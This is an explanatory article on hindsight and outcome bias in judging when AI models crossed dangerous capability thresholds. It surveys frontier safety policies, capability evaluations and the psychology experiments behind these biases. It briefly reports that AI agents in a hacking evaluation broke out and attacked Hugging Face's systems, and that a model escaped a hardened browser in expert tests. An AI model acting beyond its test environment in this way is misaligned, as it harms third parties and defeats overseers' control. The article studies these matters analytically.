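# Hindsight bias in judging when AI crossed dangerous capability thresholds

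## Capability thresholds and the questions asked about them afterwards

A capability threshold is a written description of a possible future ability that would make an AI model seriously dangerous, such as coaching an amateur through building a biological weapon. The developer that writes it also plans stronger safeguards for any model that reaches the threshold. Most large AI companies now have such thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a nonprofit that tests advanced models, lists twelve developers with published policies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

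After a model causes harm, or a company announces that its newest system has crossed a capability threshold, courts, journalists and the company's own staff want to know when the ability first appeared and whether anyone could have predicted it. They already know the outcome when they ask. Psychologists have found that people in that position overestimate how foreseeable the outcome was, a tendency they call hindsight bias.

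### Why developers wrote thresholds

The underlying idea is a conditional promise that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the company waits until they are. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The safeguards are hard to build. Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding "jailbreaks", patterns of dialogue that get round the refusals. Anyone who steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can remove the refusals. Requiring companies to solve both problems fully for every model would burden many harmless ones.

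A conditional promise also suits people who disagree about how close the danger is. Those who expect dangerous models soon can expect safeguards soon, while those who think the danger is remote can expect little expense beyond some testing. Karnofsky also thought it would give security teams a goal to hire towards and regulators a trial run of rules they might later enforce. At a summit in South Korea in 2024, sixteen companies committed to setting thresholds for severe risks.

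Only some harmful abilities qualify for a capability threshold. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* gives five criteria: the risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either too sudden to stop or impossible to undo. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, defined severity roughly in dollars, as a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. By his reasoning, fraud might not qualify, because early cases would push banks to improve detection before losses grew that large.

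Biological weapons are the standard example. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. Few people have the expertise to build such a weapon, and even fewer also want to. If a model could supply the expertise, wanting to build one would be the only remaining requirement.

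OpenAI has a "High" threshold for cyberattack and a stricter "Critical" one. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches Critical if it can do either of two things. The first is to find flaws that defenders do not yet know about in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human involvement. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from only a general goal.

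The threshold for automated AI research is the most abstract. Anthropic counts it as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers for at most five times what they cost, or if AI progress speeds up, or is expected to speed up, to two years' worth in one year for reasons that plausibly trace to automation. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. Two years' progress in one would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The worry is that AI that speeds up AI research could bring on all the other dangers before anyone has prepared for them.

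OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns meaningful help to novices. The 2025 forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that this could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. When people later dispute whether a model crossed a threshold like this, they may disagree about what the threshold means even though they agree about everything the model did.

### From a written threshold to a decision

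Once a threshold exists, the developer has to find out how close its models are to it. It does this with capability evaluations, which test what a model can do and are usually run before release or soon after. The ideal evaluation for the biological threshold would give determined non-experts a laboratory and the model, tell them to make and release a weapon, and compare their results with those of a group without the model. Nobody can run that test, so testers use harmless laboratory work of similar difficulty or, far more often, questions about biology and chemistry.

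A model that does badly on easy tests is probably far from the threshold, but one that does well could be near it or still far away. Karnofsky therefore proposed that each threshold come with "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run. If a model passes those, no practical test could show that it lacks the ability, and he thought developers should then treat it as a strong possibility that the model has it.

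Results also depend on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and extra training that testers use to bring out a model's abilities. Poor elicitation can make a capable model look incapable. Anthropic acknowledged in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of a large underestimate was low. Testers can also overestimate a model that has already seen the answers. OpenAI's model Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company worried that the benchmark had contaminated the training data, so it built a new set from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra far outperformed its predecessor on those too, and found and used two unreported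 flaws in the process.

The judgment that follows is often less definite than "yes" or "no". On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. On September 1, it said that Astra did meet the threshold. By then, in expert-led tests, the model had escaped the protections of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. Anthropic has found its research threshold harder to settle. In February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version then in force, but added that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

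Safeguards are meant to follow the judgment about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, extended automatic monitoring to everything the model did as an agent, and planned to give a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities first. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the general release on September 3.

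A company can also apply protections before it knows whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began preparing a stronger set of protections, called ASL-3, when its latest model did not need them, because it expected coming models to get closer to the biological threshold. The company then released Claude Opus 4 under those protections without having determined whether the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in *Activating ASL-3 protections* that it might remove or adjust them if it determined that the model had not.

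Two kinds of published document let outsiders follow this sequence. A system card comes out with a new model and describes that model's tests and safeguards. A risk report covers the risk from a developer's models taken together. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and must discuss in it whether the company believes it has crossed its thresholds and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Either kind of document may change after publication. OpenAI (2026) made dated changes to the GPT-6 Astra system card on September 22, to take account of revised alignment tests, and again on September 29. A reader who wants to know what OpenAI had told the public at release needs the version from that day.

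Because developers write both documents about themselves, outside organisations such as METR and the UK government's AI Security Institute test their models or check their reasoning. Under its policy, Anthropic bars reviewers of its risk reports from having a financial interest in the company, gives them a nearly unredacted text, and asks for public comments within 30 days. Such a review is compulsory only when Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, requests one, or when a heavily redacted report covers a model over the automated research threshold.

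### Ability is not the same as risk

A capability threshold describes what a model can do, while a risk threshold defines how much harm, at what likelihood, is too much. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) takes its examples from older industries. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators call a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. An AI equivalent might limit the increase in the probability that criminals use a model to cause a stated amount of economic damage.

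Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds, because people ultimately care about harm. But nobody can yet estimate the risk from an AI model nearly as reliably as aviation engineers can estimate risk from recorded failure rates. Koessler and colleagues therefore advise companies to decide how much risk is acceptable, work out roughly which capabilities would push risk above that level, and then base their decisions mainly on those capabilities.

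Showing that a model was over a capability threshold on a given day is not enough to prove that releasing it was too dangerous. The same model poses very different risks when only forty vetted scientists can use it than when the public can. The risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how carefully firms that sell synthetic DNA screen their customers.

### Three questions for a later judge

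People who look back at a threshold tend to treat three separate questions as one: when the capability appeared, whether anyone could have known at the time, and whether the developer's decision was reasonable.

An invented case shows how widely the answers can differ. A company sets a threshold for models that can break into a well-defended office network without human help. In February its testers try a new model on forty practice networks, and it breaks into three. They ask for two more weeks to try better tools. The managers, who want to launch before a rival does, refuse and release the model in March with ordinary safeguards. In July an academic group publishes a new method for getting models to plan long tasks. In September thieves apply the method to the unaltered March model and steal a hospital's patient records.

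The model had the capability by March if a model can have an ability that nobody yet knows how to bring out. Otherwise, the date is July. The company probably could not have known about the capability, since the method for bringing it out did not exist in February and was unlikely to be found in two more weeks. Releasing the model was still a bad decision, and would have been just as bad without the theft, because the managers knew that their own testers considered the work unfinished and overruled them to win a race.

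Suppose instead that the method had been public for a year and the testers overlooked it, but the company put strong protections on the model anyway, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. That company made a good decision even though it didn't know what it could have known.

Asking whether an ability could have been found earlier is a poor test, because someone who looks in the right place for long enough can find almost any ability, and after the event everyone knows where the right place was. A fairer test is whether a competent team would have found it with the methods, time and money available then. Even a developer that intends to review itself honestly can depart from this standard. Anthropic has committed to revisiting certain decisions to use models internally and discussing whether they "appear reasonable in light of any noteworthy new information". That is a sensible way to improve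 later decisions, but it is a different question from whether the original decision was reasonable given the information available at the time. New information can settle that question only by revealing what people knew then.

Blame depends on separating what could have been foreseen from what became clear only afterwards. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and in November California sued OpenAI. The state alleges that OpenAI tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public" (quoted in AFP, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The attorney general now calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (quoted in Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

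Some evidence from before the event supports the state. In December 2025 OpenAI warned that it was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported the scores behind the warning, which were 27% on a hacking exercise for the August 2025 model and 76% for the November model. But a warning that models are getting better at hacking is much less specific than a warning that agents will leave a test and attack another company. Based on tests run after the incident, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented it. That claim is also made in hindsight, since the people who ran the tests knew by then exactly which behaviour to stop. If it is right, effective protection existed but was not operating where it was needed, which could hurt the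 company's defence as easily as help it.

Learning from a failure also depends on the answers, because different failures need different remedies. If testers missed an ability through poor elicitation, the company needs better testers or more time. If managers ignored a clear result, better tests won't fix the problem. If no reasonable effort would have revealed the ability, the company needs a wider safety margin, with safeguards in place well before test results require them.

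When a model crosses a capability threshold without causing harm, that may mean the threshold was too low, the safeguards worked, or nobody tried to misuse the model, which makes it hard to decide where to set the next threshold. The 2025 forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes judging today's models by commitments people might have written in 2020, such as pausing once AI showed what looked like deception, and concludes that companies should now pause. This has some merit as a check on drifting standards. But the post's author drew up the 2020 list in 2025, knowing what models had since done, and it is hard to say how many people in 2020 would have chosen those items.

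Hindsight can also affect trust in warnings. OpenAI's statement in August that it could not rule out Critical looks prescient because the firmer finding came within a month. But if further work showed that Claude Opus 4 had never reached the threshold, critics could easily call Anthropic's precaution a false alarm, even though Anthropic had claimed only to be unsure. Developers who expect that treatment have a reason not to disclose their next doubt.

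## What experiments show about hindsight bias

Historians had long suspected that events look more inevitable afterwards than they did at the time. In the early 1970s, Baruch Fischhoff found a way to measure this. His 1975 paper, *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, reports three experiments on several hundred Israeli students. Most later research on hindsight bias uses some version of these experiments or of a companion study on memory.

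### One war, four endings

Fischhoff gave each student a passage of about 150 words on an event that the student was unlikely to know. One passage described a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they fought bravely on terrain that suited their raids. The older British commanders were used to fighting on the plains, where enemies ran away. Students then assigned probabilities to four possible outcomes, adding up to 100%.

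One group read only the passage. Four other groups read the same passage with an added final sentence that presented an outcome as true, a different one for each group. The British won, so three of these groups read a false outcome. Fischhoff distributed the questionnaires at random, so any difference between the groups' answers had to come from the added sentence or from chance. The table gives the average answers of one hundred English-speaking students, twenty to a group.

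| Outcome | Probability from students who heard no outcome | Probability from students who heard that this outcome happened | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% | 2.6 |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% | 2.3 |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% | 1.9 |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% | 2.6 |

The last column compares odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Students who had not heard who won gave the British odds of 33.8 to 66.2, or about 0.51. Students who had heard of a British victory gave odds of 57.2 to 42.8, or about 1.34. Hearing of the victory therefore multiplied the odds by about 2.6.

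Fischhoff ran the experiment six times, using the Gurkha war, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and the cases of two psychotherapy patients. That gave him 24 comparisons like the four in the table, and in all 24 students gave an outcome a higher probability when they believed it had happened. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points, and the average likelihood ratio was 1.96, roughly a doubling of the odds. The British victory produced the largest rise in percentage points, so the effect was usually smaller than in that example. The odds tended to rise most for unlikely outcomes. Students gave one outcome of the Atlanta passage a probability of 11.2% without a report that it had happened and 30.6% with one, which multiplies the odds by 3.5.

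Only 2.1% of the students who were told an outcome gave it a probability of 100%. Fischhoff named the effect "creeping determinism" because his students moved towards seeing the outcome as inevitable, but most stopped well short of that.

The students also rated, on a seven-point scale, how much each fact in the passage had mattered. Students who believed the British had won gave an average of 5.78 to the fact that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses, their highest rating for any of the twelve facts. Those who believed the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.11, and those who had heard no outcome gave it 4.28. Presumably the reverses look like the lesson that made victory possible only to someone who believes the British won. Not every rating shifted like this. All the groups thought it important that the governor-general had decided to deal with the Gurkhas "once and for all".

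A higher probability in hindsight isn't necessarily a mistake, because an outcome can be evidence about how likely it was, and nobody knows the true chance of a Gurkha victory in 1814. So in Experiment 2, Fischhoff gave 80 students the same passages, each with an outcome, and asked them to answer as they would have if they hadn't known what happened. Students who could do this would give the same answers, on average, as students who really didn't know.

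Students mostly couldn't ignore the outcome they had been told. The average gap was still 9.2 points, not significantly smaller than the original 10.8, and 13 of 16 comparisons went the predicted way. Two of the three exceptions came from the Gurkha passage. Students trying to ignore a British victory gave it a probability of 29.8%, almost the same as the 29.4% given by students who hadn't been told of one. Fischhoff could see no reason for the weak result except sampling error. The same passage had produced both his largest effect and several of his smallest, which is a good reason not to rely on any single comparison from groups of about twenty.

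Their ratings of the facts had shifted too. Students trying to ignore a British victory believed they would have noticed the importance of the sentence about the officers' setbacks anyway, while students trying to ignore a Gurkha victory believed they would have seen that the same sentence hardly mattered.

Experiment 3 comes closest to what a court or a journalist does. Fischhoff asked 94 students, only some of whom knew an outcome, to guess how other students who had not known the outcome had answered. The guessers who knew an outcome thought their peers had given it a probability 8.7 points higher, on average, than the other guessers thought, and their guesses were higher in 14 of 16 comparisons. They seem to have imagined what they would have said themselves and assumed that everyone else had said the same.

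### Forecasts that people remember making

An official who says "I warned about this at the time" is relying on memory, which Fischhoff's passages did not test. *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) tested it with real events whose outcomes nobody yet knew. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth asked Israeli students for the probability of fifteen possible results of each trip, such as a meeting with Mao or an agreement on a joint space programme. They did not tell the students that they would question them again. Two weeks to several months later, they asked the same students to recall their original probabilities or, if they had forgotten, to write down the ones they would have given. The students then marked which results they believed had happened.

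About three-quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened. Only 57% tended to remember giving lower probabilities than they really had to events they believed had not happened, which could easily be chance. The first error may become more common with time, since it affected 67% of students after two weeks and 84% after several months, but with so few students that difference is of borderline statistical significance.

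Fischhoff and Beyth also fitted a line to the typical answers. The line implies that a student who had originally given an event a 20% chance, and then believed it had happened, would remember having said about 61%. Some points on the line rest on five or fewer judgments, so the exact figure is not very reliable, but with a change of that kind, the student would remember calling the event likely when they had called it unlikely.

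As a result, the students remembered few surprises. By their own account of what happened, 10% of the events they had originally given no chance had occurred, as had 16% of those they had given a 5% chance. But when Fischhoff and Beyth used the remembered forecasts instead, almost none of the events rated improbable had occurred.

Misremembering a forecast can lead people to draw the wrong lesson from a surprise. Suppose someone gave an event a 30% chance, was unprepared when it happened, and now remembers having said 50%. He resolves to prepare in future for anything he gives a 50% chance. He will still be unprepared the next time an event he rated at 30% happens, because he has forgotten that he gave the first one the same chance.

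Making a forecast did little to prevent hindsight bias. Students who had written down numbers months before, and could not look back at them, showed much the same distortion as students who had made no forecast and only said afterwards what they would have predicted.

People can also misremember how confident they were in their own abilities. In an experiment in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, 399 people recalled how confident they had been before a task, and their memories had shifted towards how well they did.

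### Three effects under one name

In *How many hindsight biases are there?*, Blank, Nestler and colleagues distinguish three separate biases. Memory distortion means recalling an earlier judgment as closer to the outcome than it was. Inevitability is the impression that, given the circumstances, the event was bound to happen. Foreseeability is the impression that one knew, or could have known, that it would happen. Roese and Vohs (2012), in their review *Hindsight Bias*, express these in everyday words as "I said it would happen", "It had to happen" and "I knew it would happen".

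Memory distortion, a sense of inevitability and a sense of foreseeability can occur separately because they depend on different things. Memory distortion depends on how well people stored the original judgment and how long ago they made it. An outcome seems more inevitable when people can find a causal explanation for it. Judging whether it was foreseeable partly involves judging oneself, so pride and the wish to avoid blame can affect the answer. Someone might believe that global air travel made a pandemic inevitable but that nobody could have foreseen the one that occurred. Blank and Nestler, in *Perceiving events as both inevitable and unforeseeable in hindsight*, found this combination in an internet study of 101 people after the German city of Leipzig failed in its bid to host the Olympic Games.

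In some studies, people judge an outcome less foreseeable once they know it. Groß and Bayen (2021), in *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, had 91 people imagine themselves in sixteen everyday situations, such as a visit to the dentist, and predict how each would turn out. After learning the outcomes, the participants rated them 12.6 points less foreseeable than before on a hundred-point scale, and 8.5 points less inevitable. Yet they remembered their own predictions for the same events as 7.2 points closer to what had happened than they really were.

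Foreseeability fell more after bad endings. One explanation is self-protection, since people need not blame themselves for a misfortune they could not have seen coming. Groß and Bayen mention an earlier study of factory layoffs in which workers who lost their jobs showed less hindsight bias than colleagues who kept theirs or people who lived nearby. They also suggest that their own participants may simply have been surprised by the bad endings, because they expected most of the situations to turn out well and were not told why things had gone wrong.

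In *Hindsight Bias and COVID-19*, Giroux, Derksen and colleagues (2022) asked Canadians and Americans in the summer of 2020 to predict COVID-19 cases and deaths in six countries. Eight to ten weeks later, they showed participants the true figures and asked them to recall their predictions. Participants remembered their predictions as closer to the true figures than they had been. In a separate experiment with 754 people, those who knew the figures also thought that an uninformed person would have guessed closer to them. Yet participants described the pandemic as both unforeseeable and avoidable, and those ratings generally did not change over the two months. The lack of change is hard to interpret because even the earlier ratings were collected after the pandemic had begun, so none came from people who did not know there would be one.

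So hindsight does not necessarily push everyone looking back at an AI threshold in the same direction. An engineer whose evaluation missed a dangerous ability has a motive to find it unforeseeable that a critic outside the company lacks. This is a guess, because the two studies were about layoffs and imagined dental appointments, not AI. But it is a reason to ask witnesses separate questions about what they expected, whether the event had to happen, and whether anyone could have predicted it, since an answer to one is poor evidence about the others.

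### Why knowing the outcome changes the answer

Fischhoff favoured an explanation he called assimilation, in which people who learn an outcome immediately fit it into what else they know about the event. They come to see the facts that help explain the outcome as important and those that pointed elsewhere as irrelevant. Because this feels like ordinary understanding, they may not notice that their view has changed. Assimilation would explain why the students' ratings of the facts shifted along with their probability estimates, and why asking them to ignore the outcome helped so little.

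A related idea is anchoring, in which a person trying to recall an earlier view starts from her present one and adjusts too little. Suppose that before Nixon's trip to China, a student gave him a 50% chance of meeting Mao. After the meeting takes place, it seems to her to have been 80% likely. She knows she must have been less sure beforehand, so she lowers her estimate to 65%. That correction feels like more than enough, but the estimate is still 15 points too high.

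Later psychologists asked whether learning the outcome damages the memory of the original judgment, or whether people forget the judgment in the ordinary way and then reconstruct it badly. In their overview of the theories, *Hindsight Bias*, Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007) give the example of people who estimate the height of the Eiffel Tower, learn that it is 300 metres, and then remember their estimates as closer to 300 than they were. Blank and Nestler, in *Cognitive process models of hindsight bias*, compare two computer models of how this might happen. In SARA, the correct answer makes related memories easier to retrieve, especially those that fit it, so someone reconstructing an old estimate draws on a biased sample. In RAFT, a person who has forgotten the estimate works it out again from her knowledge of the subject, which the correct answer has changed.

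If RAFT is right, hindsight bias is a side effect of learning. Experiments from 2023 that *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* set out to replicate give this some support. People misremembered their earlier estimates even when they had learned only the values of other objects of the same kind, and they also became better at estimating the values of new objects.

Memory models explain less about why an event comes to seem inevitable. Most psychologists explain that by how people account for an outcome's causes. Roese and Vohs conclude that the better the story leading to an outcome, the stronger the bias. Even a surprising outcome can increase it if people find an explanation that removes the surprise. This fits the results of Groß and Bayen, whose participants saw surprising outcomes without explanations and found them less inevitable than before.

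Some hindsight bias may come from how people understand the task. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, gave 90 participants short accounts of situations with two possible results, such as an attempt to weaken a hurricane with a chemical. When an account ended with the actual result, which participants were supposed to disregard, they estimated its probability at 58.9% on average. When they then read the same account without its last line, their average estimate was 49.2%, close to the 49.8% given by people who had never known the result.

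Participants could not have recovered so completely if learning the result had permanently overwritten their earlier view. Salmen and colleagues suspect that people take a prominently displayed outcome as a hint to use it, whatever the instructions say. Their evidence is weakened by the fact that they had told participants in advance how foresight and hindsight answers usually differ, so some may have lowered their numbers because they knew which direction was expected. Two weeks later, the answers of the 64 participants who returned followed whichever answer they had given last, even though all of them had seen the result by then.

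Blank, Musch and Pohl concluded that no single theory explains all of hindsight bias, probably because several processes produce it. That seems right, since a theory of how people rebuild a forgotten number is unlikely to explain why laid-off workers say they didn't see the layoffs coming.

### How large the effect is

In the typical experiment, people who know the answer overestimate how predictable it was, but not "vastly", the word used in the definition of hindsight bias on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk.

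Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and found an average correlation of .17 between knowing an outcome and judging it more likely. They called this small. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, pooled 95 studies and reported an average of d = .39, with a 95% confidence interval of .36 to .42. The measure d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. The later figure looks more than twice as large, but the scales differ. With two groups of equal size, the conversion is

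d = 2r / √(1 − r²),

which turns a correlation of .17 into a d of about .35. The two reviews found almost the same thing, and what remains in dispute is how much an effect of that size matters.

If answers follow a bell curve, d = .39 means that a randomly chosen person who knows the outcome will give a higher estimate than a randomly chosen person who doesn't about 61% of the time. With no effect, the figure would be 50%. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham estimated the share of people who would make a different decision because of the bias. Their minimum was zero, and their maximum ranged from 7% to 27%, depending on how familiar the task was and what kind of outcome people heard about.

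A modest hindsight bias can change the verdict in close cases but not in clear ones. Suppose that Fischhoff's average likelihood ratio of 1.96 applied to judgments about AI, and that a well-informed person in February would have given a model a 10% chance of enabling a serious attack by September. After the attack, a judge would put the February chance at about 18%, which is still far too low to conclude that "they should have known". If the well-informed estimate had been 40%, however, the judge would put it at about 57%, and would wrongly conclude that the attack had been more likely than not.

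The pooled averages may also be too high for disputes about AI thresholds. Both reviews found unusually large effects in studies that used "almanac" questions, which test general knowledge such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Guilbault and colleagues also found larger effects for neutral outcomes than for good or bad ones. Disputes about AI thresholds concern real events, and the outcomes that start them are often bad.

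Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have given conflicting results. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, reran Experiment 2, in which students tried to ignore the outcome, with 890 people and found d = 0.60, well above the pooled average. They also repeated a 1977 study of how people judge scientific results, with 608 people. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, gives the effect in that replication as d = 0.40. People who learned how a study had come out were more confident that it would come out the same way again.

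Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study*, also reran Experiment 2, with 431 Brazilians, and found no significant difference between those who knew the outcome and those who did not. An exploratory analysis of all their comparisons combined gave d = 0.12. On the same bell-curve assumption, this means the person who knows the outcome would give the higher estimate only about 53 times in 100. The reported 95% confidence interval, 0.07 to 0.37, is oddly lopsided for an estimate of 0.12 and may contain a misprint. As printed, it lies entirely above zero and points to a small effect, but a corrected interval might include zero, which would leave open whether there was any effect.

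FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful and two failed replications of the 1975 paper, but the two failures may well be a single project. One is the Brazilian study, and the other is a 2024 work by Pinto that reports its result in nearly the same words. If so, there is one large success and one smaller failure, which do not overturn two reviews covering decades of research. They do suggest that the effect of these particular short passages varies more between populations than the experiment's fame would lead people to expect.

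Fischhoff's *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) concludes that later studies have found the bias in a wide variety of laboratory and real settings, and that it makes people too harsh on themselves and others. Because the paper is the field's founder reflecting on studies he especially likes, it is weaker evidence of how large or reliable the effect is than a systematic count would be. It is more useful on why the bias matters. He thinks the bias does the most damage by making people feel too little surprise, because those who believe they saw everything coming have no reason to question how they make predictions.

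### From students to judges of AI

Few if any researchers have measured hindsight bias in judgments about AI thresholds, so the evidence comes from other subjects. Some of those studies used a similar task. Fischhoff's students considered a one-off event and a handful of facts that pointed in different directions, and were asked what somebody else would have thought. A reporter who rereads a system card after an incident is doing much the same thing. The students' view of how much the officers' setbacks mattered depended on the outcome they were told, which suggests that a minor test result might seem more important to the reporter because of the incident.

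Other experiments test how people judge timing. Blank, Musch and Pohl describe studies in which people watch a blurred picture slowly sharpen. Once they know what the picture shows, they think that they or other people could recognise it much earlier than anyone did. A similar study found that people misjudge when the answer to an anagram became obvious. This is backdating, which means dating an event earlier than anyone recognised it at the time. These experiments are the nearest laboratory equivalent to asking when a model first became dangerous, but their answers are easier to check because the experimenter has a record of when each person recognised the picture.

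The people who judge AI also know far more about their subject than the students knew about Nepal. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found that familiarity with a task affects the size of the bias, but Roese and Vohs list studies that found the bias in medical diagnosis and auditing, so expertise probably doesn't fully protect against it. Investigators can also spend months with emails and test logs, and may be able to look up what people thought instead of imagining it, while a student who spent half an hour on a questionnaire had no reason to check anything.

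Real cases also differ from Fischhoff's experiment in the evidence people have. He gave all his groups the same passage, so he could attribute any gap between their answers to what he told them about the outcome. People who later argue about a model's abilities usually know the outcome and also have new tests, better prompting methods and other companies' results. If they now think the danger was obvious, that may be partly bias and partly better evidence, and it's impossible to tell from their answers alone how much each contributed.

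Fischhoff also told students plainly who had won, whereas people often disagree about whether an AI model crossed a threshold. The Nixon study is a better guide because its students frequently disagreed with one another, and with the press, about what had happened on the trips. Fischhoff and Beyth therefore compared each student's memory with what that student believed had happened. If the same pattern holds for AI, someone who thinks a model crossed a threshold in March and someone who thinks it never did could both remember their old forecasts as better than they were, with errors in opposite directions.

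Nobody assigns outcomes to AI companies at random. Inquiries mostly begin after something has gone wrong, and the Nixon study found the clearest distortion for events people believed had happened. Fewer investigators examine the many cases in which a company worried about a model and nothing followed.

A direct test would not be hard to design. A researcher could give five groups of professional evaluators the evaluation results that a company had in February. One group would see only those results, while each of the other four would also read a different account of what the model had done by September. All five groups would then say what a competent team should have concluded in February.

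## When learning from an outcome is legitimate and when it is not

Someone who ignored outcomes would learn nothing from accidents, but it is easy to be wrong about what an outcome is evidence of. A person looking back at a disaster may use it to revise how likely such disasters are, what people could have known beforehand, or how good their decision was. In general, the outcome supports only the first of these revisions. What people could have known depends on the evidence available to them, and the quality of their decision depends on how they used it.

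### The fifth war

Fischhoff gave an example of proper learning from an outcome in the paper that introduced the Gurkha experiment. In it, a judge knows of four wars just like the one in the experiment, and knows that the Gurkhas won two of them, so he gives them a 50% chance in a fifth. After they win it, he should raise his estimate for a sixth. Fischhoff didn't say by how much, but a simple count gives three victories in five, or 60%.

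Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the belief is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the belief is false. Here the belief is that the Gurkhas will win the sixth war. The judge's odds rose from 1 (50 to 50) to 1.5 (60 to 40), so he treated a victory in the fifth war as 1.5 times as likely if the Gurkhas will win the sixth as if they will lose it.

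How much he should change his estimate depends on how much he already knew. After twenty victories in forty wars, one more should raise his estimate only from 50% to 51%. Someone who knew of no earlier wars, and thought every possible rate of victory equally likely, should go from 50% to 67% after a single win, which doubles the odds. Fischhoff's students also roughly doubled the odds on average, so their main error was being unable to set the change aside when asked, rather than making too large a change.

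Now suppose that a British commander planned the fifth war on the assumption that the Gurkhas had a 50% chance of winning. He loses, and a member of the board of inquiry tells him that he should have known the chance was 60%. That figure includes the result of the fifth war, which had not happened when he made his plans. If the British had won, the Gurkhas would have had two victories in five wars, and the same board member could have told him that the chance was only 40% and he had been too timid. The board member could fault his estimate whoever won, even though it was the best one available. It was also the average of the two estimates he might hold after the war. He would deserve criticism only if he still used 50% when planning a sixth war.

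The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gave every company that tests hacking agents reason to raise its estimate of how likely an escape is. A company that carried on in August as if nothing had happened would be at fault. But whether its June estimate was careless depends on the evidence available then.

### What an accident reveals about the people involved

A bad outcome is legitimate evidence of a bad decision in one case, when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. As Baron and Hershey (1988) point out in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, judges often don't know this, and the outcome is then a clue to it. Governments investigate space-shuttle accidents but seldom investigate policies that turned out well. This is sensible if accidents are more common where people have been careless.

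Suppose that one company in four is careless, and that a careless company has a 6% chance of a serious accident in a given year while a careful one has a 2% chance. An accident is three times as likely at a careless company, so learning that one happened triples the odds that the company was careless, from 1:3 to 1:1, which raises the probability from 25% to 50%. This is enough to justify an investigation but not to find the company at fault.

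An accident is weaker evidence of carelessness the more investigators know about what the company did. Once they have the test results, emails and budget requests, they can see how careful it was. If it did everything a careful company would do, it was one of the unlucky 2%, and the accident is no longer evidence against it. In practice, investigators never get everything, and the company may have written much of what they do get. Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes deserve more weight when decision-makers have a motive to hide what they knew. A judge who gives the accident extra weight for that reason should be able to say what information is missing.

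The details of an accident can also be more informative than the fact that it happened. If the attacker used a trick that had been public for a year, investigators have learned that the company could have found it. But the evidence against the company is the trick's publication date, which would have counted just as much if a friendly researcher had discovered the problem and nobody had been harmed.

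### Good decisions that end badly

Outcome bias means judging the quality of a decision by its outcome, even when the outcome gives no information about what the decider could have known. It differs from hindsight bias, which distorts the estimate of how likely the outcome was. A person can know the exact probability of winning a gamble, remember it correctly and still think worse of the decision to gamble because it lost.

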